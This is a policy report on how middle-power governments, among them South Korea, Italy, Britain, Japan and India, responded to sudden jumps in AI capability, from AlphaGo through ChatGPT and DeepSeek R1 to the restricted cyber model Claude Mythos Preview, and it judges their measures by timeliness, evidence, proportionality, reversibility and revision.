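# How middle powers respond to sudden jumps in AI capability

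## Which countries are middle powers in AI, and what counts as a sudden jump?

Companies in the United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models. Other governments have to regulate, buy and defend against systems they had no part in making, and they often learn of a large advance on the day a company announces it. Policy writers call many of them middle powers in AI. These are countries and blocs, such as Japan, Canada and the European Union, that have influence in markets, rules or diplomacy but are not one of the two leading AI powers. South Korea faced this problem early, in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. The South Korean government announced a response within days. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting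 software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Two months later, Anthropic suspended that model's successors because of a US government order.

South Korea did well for its resources but still produced far fewer notable AI models in 2025 than the United States or China. Its science ministry counted eight South Korean models, 35 Chinese and 59 American, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

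### What makes a middle power

The term is older in international relations, where scholars have never agreed on its definition. Some define middle powers by their material capabilities, others by their function in the international system, their norms or their conduct. Cooper, Higgott and Nossal, as summarised by Jordaan (2003), identify them by their foreign policy behaviour, which a state's size or rank shapes but does not determine. Jordaan also separates traditional middle powers, such as Australia, Canada and Norway, from emerging ones, such as Argentina, Malaysia and South Africa. Governments have added to the confusion by calling themselves middle powers. *Is Australia a middle power?*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, recounts how Kevin Rudd used the label as Australian prime minister to claim a place in larger international forums, with mixed success. Critics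 questioned whether the label meant much if a country could simply claim it. In *Is anyone a middle power?*, Robertson and Carr (2023) argue for treating the concept as historical. They write that, over its long use, it came to include the assumptions that middle powers look outward, work through multilateral bodies and behave as good international citizens.

AI policy has mostly dropped those assumptions but kept the idea of rank. The policy writer Anton Leicht uses "AI middle powers" to mean the most advanced economies other than the United States and China, and names Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no developer of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so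 far) but has some leverage over how others deploy them, through its market, regional influence or rule-making. This definition adds Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members.

The position-based definition is better for studying sudden advances, because a government's options in the first week depend less on its GDP than on whether it has any authority over the developer. But it groups together very different countries. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, composite scores for economic, military, technological and diplomatic weight range from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France, and a response that works for France may be out of reach for Kenya.

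France and Canada are close to the upper limit of the group. Schwab and colleagues set that limit at 10^26 operations of training compute, a figure they take from a Californian law, and check it against outside estimates as of 30 July 2026. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, and both fall below the limit. One much larger training run could move France out of the group, though its government would know no more about American models than before. It therefore makes sense to keep both countries in the group, because a national developer below the frontier gives a government engineers to call and perhaps a fallback, but no authority over the model that caused the alarm.

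The United Kingdom is harder to classify. Schwab and colleagues count it as a middle power, and Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain also has the AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that tests advanced models and advises government. AISI published its own test results for Mythos Preview in the month the model was announced, which few other middle powers could have done. Britain's access to information about advanced models is therefore closer to that of the United States than to Canada's, but its control over them is similar to Canada's.

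The EU, whose members France and Germany also appear separately in the sample, comes closest to regulating the model itself. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. A European company could therefore face the Act's heaviest duties while its home country still counts as having no frontier developer. The reach of EU rules outside Europe is disputed. Schwab and colleagues report one argument that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, which would confine the rules' effect to Europe. They also report the opposing argument that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, and that customising a model for each market costs too much, so the code becomes a global baseline for the companies that sign it. In either case, the EU's influence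 comes from controlling access to its market, so it has little influence when a developer keeps a model off general sale.

### Exposure without control

Schwab and colleagues write that each middle power has to govern models "built elsewhere, by companies it cannot license or tax". One of their examples is sexual imagery of children. A developer's choices about training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and the images can then appear in any country where the model is available. A government there can prosecute the user or fine the platform, but it cannot retrain the model.

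A middle power's government also has little information about AI capabilities. Schwab and colleagues cite work from Chatham House, the London policy institute, that lists private firms' control of capability data among the structural obstacles to global coordination. A finance ministry may have to rely on a company's blog post to judge the threat to its country's banks. Middle powers still face the full effects of a jump in capability. Leicht argues that their safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to first-rate foreign defensive systems, and that their share of the economic gains depends on computing power and foreign policy. According to Brookings, they could end up formally sovereign but with less control in practice.

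These countries do have leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and materials that American companies need to build AI hardware. But Brookings advises against using those positions to apply pressure, and supply-chain pressure would in any case work too slowly for a problem that needs an answer within days.

### Four events that governments tend to treat as one

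A capability jump is an advance large or unexpected enough to overturn the assumptions behind a government's current policy. This definition is deliberately relative, so the same model can be a jump for a government that assumed slow progress and a routine update for one that had followed the test results. Three other kinds of event produce similar headlines but call for different responses.

The clearest recent case of a real advance comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network that AISI uses as a test. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

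At other times, awareness jumps while the technology improves at its usual pace. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, gave the public a free chat interface to a kind of language model that developers had been able to pay to use for months. Ministers who first learned about language models that winter were reacting to a real change in public use, but specialists could have briefed them on the underlying capability earlier.

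A fall in price or an open release changes who can use a capability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, anyone could download its weights, the trained parameters that make a model run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in its collection *Open-weight models* that R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. But Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that a closed model had reached R1's general level 130 days earlier.

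An access shock occurs when a developer or its government suddenly cuts off access to a frontier model, and it can happen without any model becoming more capable. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Confusing these events leads to the wrong remedy. An awareness shock calls for explanation and perhaps nothing else. After an open release, governments urgently need to know who now has the capability and what they might do with it. After a loss of access, they first need to keep services running. Real cases often mix these events. The Mythos announcement combined an advance with a burst of attention and restricted access, and sceptics soon asked how much of it was advance. Epoch AI took up the question in June 2026, noting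 the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had brought no catastrophe. Matching scores are weak evidence against a jump, though, because two companies can make the same leap in the same month. Telling a sudden jump from steady progress requires a long run of results on the same tasks, such as AISI's charts, which go back to models from November 2022. A government without such a series, or a partner that has one, can only guess on the first day whether a jump has occurred.

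### How long a restricted advance stays restricted

When a developer withholds a dangerous model, it delays public access to that level of ability until someone publishes a similarly capable open-weight model, which anybody can download and run without the developer's permission. Nobody can then recall the copies or enforce safeguards on them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this delay a "preparation time" for defenders, and it is also roughly the time a government has to respond.

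Raschka estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting the days between the release of an open model's weights and the earlier release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI uses its own general index for overall ability and a separate one for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on the hacking index. AISI runs its own cyber tasks. An undated analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, compares benchmarks whose questions are public with those whose questions are secret.

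| Source | Date | Ability measured | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Overall | 93 days |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
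| *How far behind are open models?* | Undated | Various, secret tests | 8 to 10 months |

The spread has causes that matter for planning. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they can see, which inflates its scores on public tests. A general score can also hide a weakness in the ability that worries a government. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind overall at launch, yet in tests published by NIST, the US standards agency, it never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 attempts, while the strongest models averaged 20 successes. A general score can also understate a particular ability. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, placed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, level with a closed model of December 2025 overall and with one of February 2026 on cyber. Finally, Raschka's count starts only when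 a closed model goes on public sale, so it leaves out any time the laboratory kept the model to itself.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which puts their release a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced. In the interval, organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and they class GLM-5.3 as similar in capability to Mythos Preview. Barry's estimate suggests a larger gap, because six to seven months, if counted back from GLM-5.3's release, reach a date before Mythos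 Preview appeared. Five months may therefore be the time it took for an open model to gain the capability that led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back, with full parity taking longer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to a similar interval. It reports that the open model, whose weights have been public since November, matched the closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

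Leicht, writing in 2025, doubted that middle powers could count on open models, because catching up is easiest early in a technical paradigm, governments may stop the release of the strongest systems, and running a large model takes a lot of hardware. Open models have kept catching up through 2026. The need for hardware still limits a country that wants to run its whole economy on them, but it offers little protection against attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

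A government might therefore plan on dangerous cyber abilities spreading in four to seven months, and prepare for four. Other dangerous abilities may spread at a different speed, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to them.

### What a measured response looks like

A measured response is timely, based on evidence, proportionate, as reversible as the case allows, and revised when facts change. Each of these criteria can be used to judge what a government did.

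- Timely: the government acts while action can still alter the outcome. After a developer withholds a model with dangerous cyber skills, a patching campaign that begins in the sixth month may begin too late.
- Evidence-based: officials can point to the test results, incident data or expert judgement behind the decision. A developer's announcement counts, as the word of an interested party.
- Proportionate: the cost and reach of the measure fit the likely harm, and the measure answers the event that took place. A national computing programme does not patch a hospital's software.
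- Reversible: the government can withdraw the measure at a bearable cost, for instance because it set an expiry date. Some harms are permanent, as with the release of dangerous weights, and may justify steps that are hard to undo.
- Revised: the policy changes when the facts do. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag stood at 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and at 4 to 7 months by July 2026, so a timetable built on the older figure would have run two to three months too long.

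Speed and evidence conflict most often. A government that acted in the first days after 7 April had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own account. The conflict is easier to manage when a measure can be reversed. An official with weak evidence can still tell power companies and banks to hurry their security updates, and little is lost if the alarm proves false, but a ban or a ten-year spending commitment needs stronger evidence. The tests also apply to what a government could have known when it decided, so a panicked measure fails them even if it happens to turn out well.

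## How did governments respond to AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek?

AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek's R1, which all came before Mythos Preview, each pushed middle powers into quick decisions. OpenAI followed ChatGPT with a more capable model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

### AlphaGo and the trillion won

AlphaGo won the last game on 15 March 2016, for a final score of 4–1. Two days later, President Park Geun-hye met officials and AI experts. The Korea Herald's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D* calls the meeting "hastily-arranged". That day the government promised to spend 1 trillion won, then about $840 million, on AI by 2020. Six large companies, including Samsung Electronics, Hyundai Motor and Naver, agreed to join a new research institute. Park also announced a council, which she would chair, to overhaul public research spending.

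Some of this was already in preparation. According to *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, an ETNews report on a trade ministry meeting held the day before the final game, the science ministry intended to support a privately run institute in the first half of the year. Officials also had an estimate that South Korean AI technology was 2.6 years behind that of the leading countries. The match seems to have accelerated and enlarged these plans. The response also fitted a long pattern of state-led technology drives, which *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem* (McFaul, Chahal and colleagues, 2023) traces back to the five-year plan of 1962. Oddly, the ministry issued its industrial strategy first, in response to public attention, and promised a fuller analysis of AI's effects on the economy and society for later in the year, according to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy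 to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*

Only about a quarter of the pledged money was new. *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a study of investment priorities by Lee Dong-wook (이동욱) from a state research-planning institute, projected from the 2016 budget that the government would have spent 744.1 billion won on the field by 2020 anyway, which left about 260 billion won of new money. The existing budget also seemed poorly suited as a response to AlphaGo, whose strength came from machine learning. Of 135.2 billion won in 2016, machine learning received 2.9 billion and brain science 47.6 billion. Experts whom Lee surveyed after the pledge ranked machine learning first among the core technologies. By then, ministries and companies were competing fiercely for grants, and some were relabelling existing projects as AI. In August, Park's council added a 768 billion won AI project.

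Other critics doubted that the state should lead at all. Before the announcement, Lee Min-hwa, a professor at the technical university KAIST, told ETNews that projects using open-source software would do more than large government-led development. In 2017, a Hanyang University economist quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* called AI investment a popular government catchphrase. A KAIST computing professor told the same newspaper that little had changed, though government, business and the media had at least begun to see AI's importance.

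The institute opened in October 2016, according to SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. That was some months later than planned. Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea* reports that each founding company was to contribute about 3 billion won, and GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the ministry had described the centre as a "pivot" for national research. The institute appears to have continued under the name AIRI. BounceWatch's start-up database entry, *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, lists a company founded in 2016 with 14 employees, working on financial services and conversational characters. The database is a weak source, but if the entry describes the same body, the institute became a small company.

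The wider policy lasted longer and, after Park's removal from office in 2017, continued under her successor, Moon Jae-in, as Korea Exposé's *AlphaGo and Our Future* describes. A national AI strategy followed in 2019 and a digital investment programme in 2020, and by 2023 ten leading universities offered AI graduate programmes with state funding, according to McFaul and colleagues. These programmes overlap with the original pledge, so it is hard to tell what the trillion won paid for.

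Judged by the five tests, South Korea acted faster than it needed to. No harm was approaching, so waiting a few months would have done little damage and would have let the expert survey come before the budget. The evidence was thin, mainly a televised Go defeat and an estimate of how far the country lagged behind. The new money was modest for an economy of that size, so the response was more proportionate than the headline made it seem, and a later government could have trimmed the five-year pledge. South Korea did best on revision, because it kept changing the programme as it learned more.

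### ChatGPT: an order, a taskforce and a code

Italy's first response to ChatGPT came from its data protection authority, the Garante, without a cabinet decision. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT there. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for training on personal data, told users too little, and did nothing to keep out young children. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate.

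In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain its data processing, state a proper legal basis for it, let people object to the use of their data in training, ask users their age, and submit a plan for stronger age checks. OpenAI met enough of these demands to restore the service on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline.

The Garante took much longer to punish OpenAI, and the penalty did not stand. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, the first under EU privacy law over generative AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that a Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged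 breaches, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. EU privacy law gives the lead in cross-border cases to the regulator where a company has its main European base. OpenAI had no such base when the Garante first acted, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), but it set one up in Ireland during the investigation.

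The annulment does little to change the assessment of the four-week block. The Garante acted within days of a documented breach, told the company how to end the restriction, and allowed the service back when most of the conditions were met. The block therefore meets the tests of timeliness, evidence, reversibility and revision. It was less clearly proportionate, because every Italian user lost the service over faults that the company might have corrected if the Garante had set a deadline. The order dealt with privacy and had no bearing on GPT-4's capabilities.

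Britain's first response was industrial policy. In March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, and on 24 April it gave the taskforce an initial £100 million. The stated aim was to build national capability and encourage safe adoption. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had written about the dangers of advanced AI, as chair, and over the summer the work shifted towards testing models for serious risks. Ministers renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and in February 2025 the AI Security Institute, whose test results appear earlier in this report.

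The government presented the institute at a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several leading developers also made a non-binding agreement to let governments test models before release. More than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, signed an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity because it focused on remote risks and gave little attention to the workers and communities already affected by AI.

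Britain acted more slowly than Italy and had hardly more evidence at the start. But its taskforce was a way to get evidence, and £100 million was a proportionate amount to spend for a government that had no other way to check what developers told it. A minister could have closed the taskforce without repealing any law. The taskforce changed purpose within a few months, which is a good example of a government revising its response.

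Japan used its G7 presidency in 2023 to put generative AI on the group's agenda. At the Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders set up a process to discuss it, and on 30 October they published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. Companies that follow the code assess risks before and after release, report on their models' limits and protect the weights from theft. In May 2024 Japan launched a group of supporting countries, many from outside the G7, and in February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting system in which companies describe how they apply the code.

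The Hiroshima process took five months, which is fast for an international text but too slow to have helped with an urgent danger. It drew more on officials' surveys of their own governments' concerns than on tests of models. Its voluntary code cost little and was easy to amend, but its reach depended on companies' willingness to take part, which mattered when the next surprise came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company.

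### DeepSeek: restricting the app or copying the achievement

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. For a week most governments did nothing in public. On 27 January, with DeepSeek's app at the top of Apple's American download chart, the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. The first official measures followed within days, evidently prompted by the market's reaction rather than the model's release.

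The Garante was the first of the four restricting authorities to act. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what data the app collected and where it stored them. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called this answer wholly inadequate and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. It had used the same emergency power against OpenAI, which wanted to return and negotiated. Because DeepSeek denied that the Garante had jurisdiction, the regulator had nobody to negotiate with, and the order became hard to reverse in practice even though the law allowed it.

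Taiwan and Australia chose narrower measures. On 31 January Taiwan's digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek, citing leaks of information to China. On 4 February Australia's Home Affairs department ordered federal bodies to remove DeepSeek products from their systems and devices, based on a security assessment. Private citizens in both countries could still use the app. The bans were timely, caused little disruption and left officials plenty of other tools. The public evidence concerned Chinese law and data storage, which is a reasonable basis for keeping official documents off a foreign server. The bans' main weakness was that neither government told the company what would make it reconsider.

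South Korea acted more slowly and won more concessions from DeepSeek. Its Personal Information Protection Commission sent the company questions on 31 January, and several ministries blocked the app on their own computers the following week. DeepSeek appointed a local representative and admitted that it had given too little thought to Korean privacy law. On 15 February it suspended new downloads on the commission's recommendation. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent user data to companies in China and the United States without consent, and that the text users typed had gone to a firm linked to ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Downloads resumed on 28 April after DeepSeek changed its privacy policy. Of the four restrictions, this one comes closest to a measured response, because the commission investigated as it acted, existing users could keep using the app, and the suspension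 ended once DeepSeek had made changes.

None of these restrictions applied to R1's weights, which people can download and run without sending data to China. Criminals can also use the model this way, without the app. The four authorities sensibly addressed a data problem and left the questions raised by the open release to others.

India treated DeepSeek's app and its models differently. On 29 January, the finance ministry told staff to keep AI tools, including ChatGPT, off office devices. The next day, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers and also build its own, perhaps within ten months. He invited proposals from developers and offered them subsidised access to about 18,700 processors. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for R1's base model cost $5.6 million. That figure excludes salaries and earlier experiments,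 but it made a national model look affordable.

As in South Korea in 2016, much of the money was already there. The cabinet had approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about 10,400 crore rupees (some $1.25 billion), in March 2024. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, to build the first model. Sarvam presented models it had trained in India in February 2026, slightly later than the ten months Vaishnaw had promised. Funding a national model suited the DeepSeek release better than a ban would have, because the news was how cheaply a model could be trained. The response was proportionate because it used an approved budget and India could stop subsidising developers who failed. But the ten-month deadline was a political promise based on DeepSeek's reported costs, and a national model does nothing to prevent misuse of DeepSeek's.

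### The cases side by side

The table counts days from the last AlphaGo game, the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 or the release of R1. The two-year mark for R1 is January 2027, so the last column gives the latest known position for the R1 cases.

| Case | Days to first action | Evidence used | Instrument | Reversibility | What survived two years on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AlphaGo | 2 | The match; estimate of national lag | Research budget, institute, council | Moderate: five-year pledge | AI as a budget priority; the institute, apparently |
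| Italy, ChatGPT | 120 (10 after the data breach) | Data breach, privacy law | Order to stop processing data | High: lifted after 4 weeks | Users' right to object; a fine that a court later annulled |
| UK, ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 103; funding at 145 | Little at first; then its own tests | Taskforce and summit | High: no legislation | The institute |
| Japan, ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 171 | Surveys of G7 governments | Voluntary code | High | The code, with company reporting |
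| Italy, R1 | 8; order at 10 | DeepSeek's replies | Order to stop processing data | High in law, low in practice | Two years not yet up |
| Taiwan, R1 | 11 | Risk of data reaching China | Ban for official bodies | High | Two years not yet up |
| Australia, R1 | 15 | Security assessment | Ban on government devices | High | Two years not yet up |
| South Korea, R1 | 11; downloads halted at 26 | Regulator's investigation | Pause in new downloads | High: ended in April 2025 | Changes to the app's privacy terms |
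| India, R1 | 10 | DeepSeek's low reported cost | Subsidised computing and models | Moderate | Models trained in India |

In these cases, how quickly a government responded was a poor guide to the quality of its response. South Korea responded to AlphaGo in two days, but on weaker evidence than it had for its slower response to DeepSeek. The comparison is limited because a privacy regulator handling a complaint has an easier task than a cabinet deciding what a new technology means for the economy.

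### What was ready for the next shock

The Garante acted 120 days after ChatGPT's release and ten days after R1's. It was faster the second time partly because it had learned from the ChatGPT case which questions to ask. European privacy regulators had also formed a joint taskforce on ChatGPT in April 2023, and in February 2025 they widened its remit to other AI systems. Australia's April 2023 order against TikTok, which was unrelated to any jump in AI capability, served as a model for its DeepSeek order. Most of the response in early 2025 relied on ordinary legal tools that staff already knew how to use.

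The bodies that governments had built specifically for advanced AI were less prominent. Bletchley led to a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, when South Korea announced plans for its own safety institute, according to Asia Business Daily. The institute opened that November, the newspaper reported in *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. It was two months old when R1 appeared, and the privacy commission led the public response. Britain's institute was more than a year old by then and could test an open model without permission. Japan's code was also in place, but DeepSeek was not among the companies that had pledged to report under it. Park's research council no longer existed because Moon's government had merged it into an older advisory body.

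South Korea appears to have responded to DeepSeek by creating a new coordinating body. On 28 March 2025, 67 days after R1's release, the Office of National Security convened the first meeting of a National AI Security Consultative Group. Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *「National AI Security Consultative Group」 Launched* (2025) lists seven members: the intelligence service, the privacy commission, the presidential committee on digital government, and the ministries for science, foreign affairs, defence and the interior. Officials attended at director-general level. The intelligence service acts as secretariat and can invite academics and companies, and a working group draws on public institutions with AI expertise. The announcement mentions the recent spread of generative AI but not DeepSeek, so the link to R1 is an inference from the timing.

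The group was a late response to R1, but its purpose was to share information and coordinate policy when the next problem arose. It cost little, and the government could easily enlarge or dissolve it. Two features of its design were questionable. The Office of National Security convenes it "whenever inter-ministerial coordination is required", so an official decides when it meets, and there is no trigger (a condition agreed in advance that would start a meeting automatically). Its seven members also did not include a financial regulator or the energy ministry, although banks and power companies are obvious targets for anyone using a model that finds software flaws.

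## What did governments do after Claude Mythos Preview was announced?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

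Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

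Anthropic mentioned continuing talks with US officials and named no other government. Britain was better placed than most because, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, its AI Security Institute had early access to the model. Countries outside the programme still benefited, since a fix that Apple or Microsoft ships reaches users everywhere. But a Japanese bank could not run the model on its own software, and the Japanese government could not check Anthropic's claims. On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). By then, Japan and South Korea had spent eight weeks preparing for a model they could not examine.

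### Britain: test results and a letter

The AI Security Institute published its results the week after the announcement. On 15 April Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, used them in an open letter to business leaders. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) said that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model the institute had assessed before, and that the institute now thought frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, down from its earlier estimate of eight.

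The ministers asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and to rehearse their response to a serious incident. They asked firms to obtain Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as updated software and strong passwords. They also asked firms to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's advice and join its free Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to possible attacks on them.

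The ministers acknowledged that none of this advice was new, but it suited the evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* tested the model on simulated networks with no active defenders, so the results were most worrying for firms with weak protection, which had the most to gain from basic security measures.

Other parts of the British state soon followed. Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, published his own letter in the Financial Times, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). The next week, the UK government announced that Jarvis had called on AI companies to help build automated defences for critical networks. Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services that week and described Mythos as "incrementally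 more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas ministers had called it substantially more capable based on the same evaluation. Ofcom still called the development a clear escalation and urged operators to keep investing in defence, so the difference in wording probably had little practical effect. But it suggests that officials can disagree about how large an advance is even when they rely on the same published test.

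### Japan: finance first, then fifteen sectors

Japan took its first public step on 24 April, 17 days after the announcement. Satsuki Katayama, the minister of finance and financial services, met the governor of the Bank of Japan, the National Cybersecurity Office, the heads of the country's three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), she called AI-enabled attacks a threat that was "already upon us". She expected a far more capable attacker to cause long disruptions, but could not yet say where or how.

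Katayama proposed a working group and compared it to a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. The comparison was generous, because Glasswing's members had the model and the Japanese group did not. But the group brought together the organisations that would have to act on any warning. Okasaka reported for Reuters that it had 36 members and that a Mizuho executive would chair it. The Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the "Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures"* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the members, along with Japanese suppliers such as Fujitsu and NTT DATA and associations of small regional banks. Katayama had wanted the suppliers in the group because they distribute the patches. The group first met on 14 May, and the agency keeps its proceedings secret.

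On 12 May the response spread beyond finance. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told Hisashi Matsumoto, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, to compile measures for the whole government as soon as possible, according to Jiji Press' *Japan's Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures*. Katayama met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on the same day, as did officials from the three big banks, which wanted access to Mythos. Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon* (2026) reports that Bessent told Katayama of plans to grant access within two weeks, but it took three.

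Ministries adopted the wider package, Project YATA-Shield ("Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI"), on 18 May. It covers 15 sectors of critical infrastructure, including telecommunications, finance and medicine, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's summary for the health sector, *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, lists nine strands of work. Five concern finding and fixing vulnerabilities, for example through closer cooperation with foreign governments and technical support from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The other four concern the people who run infrastructure and government systems, and one of these would extend the financial sector's early work to other sectors.

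With YATA-Shield, the government also asked software suppliers to use advanced AI to remove flaws before release and to get patches to customers early. It asked infrastructure operators to treat security spending as a necessary investment, and planned to have the National Cybersecurity Office audit its own agencies. Officials borrowed Britain's emphasis on basic protection and US advice on isolating systems and restoring them after an attack. For a country without access to the model, reusing allies' work was a sensible way to save time.

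Four days later, the Financial Services Agency's *Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions in Response to Changes in Threat* (2026) turned the general aims into nine steps, with a suggested timeframe of about a month. Banks should decide which services matter most, starting with those open to the internet, and then close unused network ports and remove spare administrator accounts on those systems. They should also check that maintenance contracts cover patching at night and on holidays, and ask whether a supplier could cope if many banks needed patches at once, since the same few companies serve most of the industry.

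Two of the steps could interrupt banking services. The agency suggested that banks consider testing patches less before installing them, and warned that this could cause more outages. It also told chief executives to set criteria for shutting down an important service before an attack reached it. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan bank lobby warns of potential service disruptions due to AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the chair of Japan's banking lobby said in June that lenders might have to suspend cash machines and online banking. The remark was less alarming than it sounded, because the agency had already asked banks to plan for such shutdowns. The agency had also passed on the British institute's caution that nobody had yet established whether such models could break into well-defended systems.

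Japanese organisations gained access to the advanced models within the next two weeks. On 29 May OpenAI agreed, in coordination with the US government, to give certain Japanese financial firms access to its own restricted model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to the Financial Services Agency (2026). Jiji Press's *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access* reports that Katayama said on 2 June that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among those newly given access to Mythos. The government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had access, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence*, although electricity and water are among the 15 sectors.

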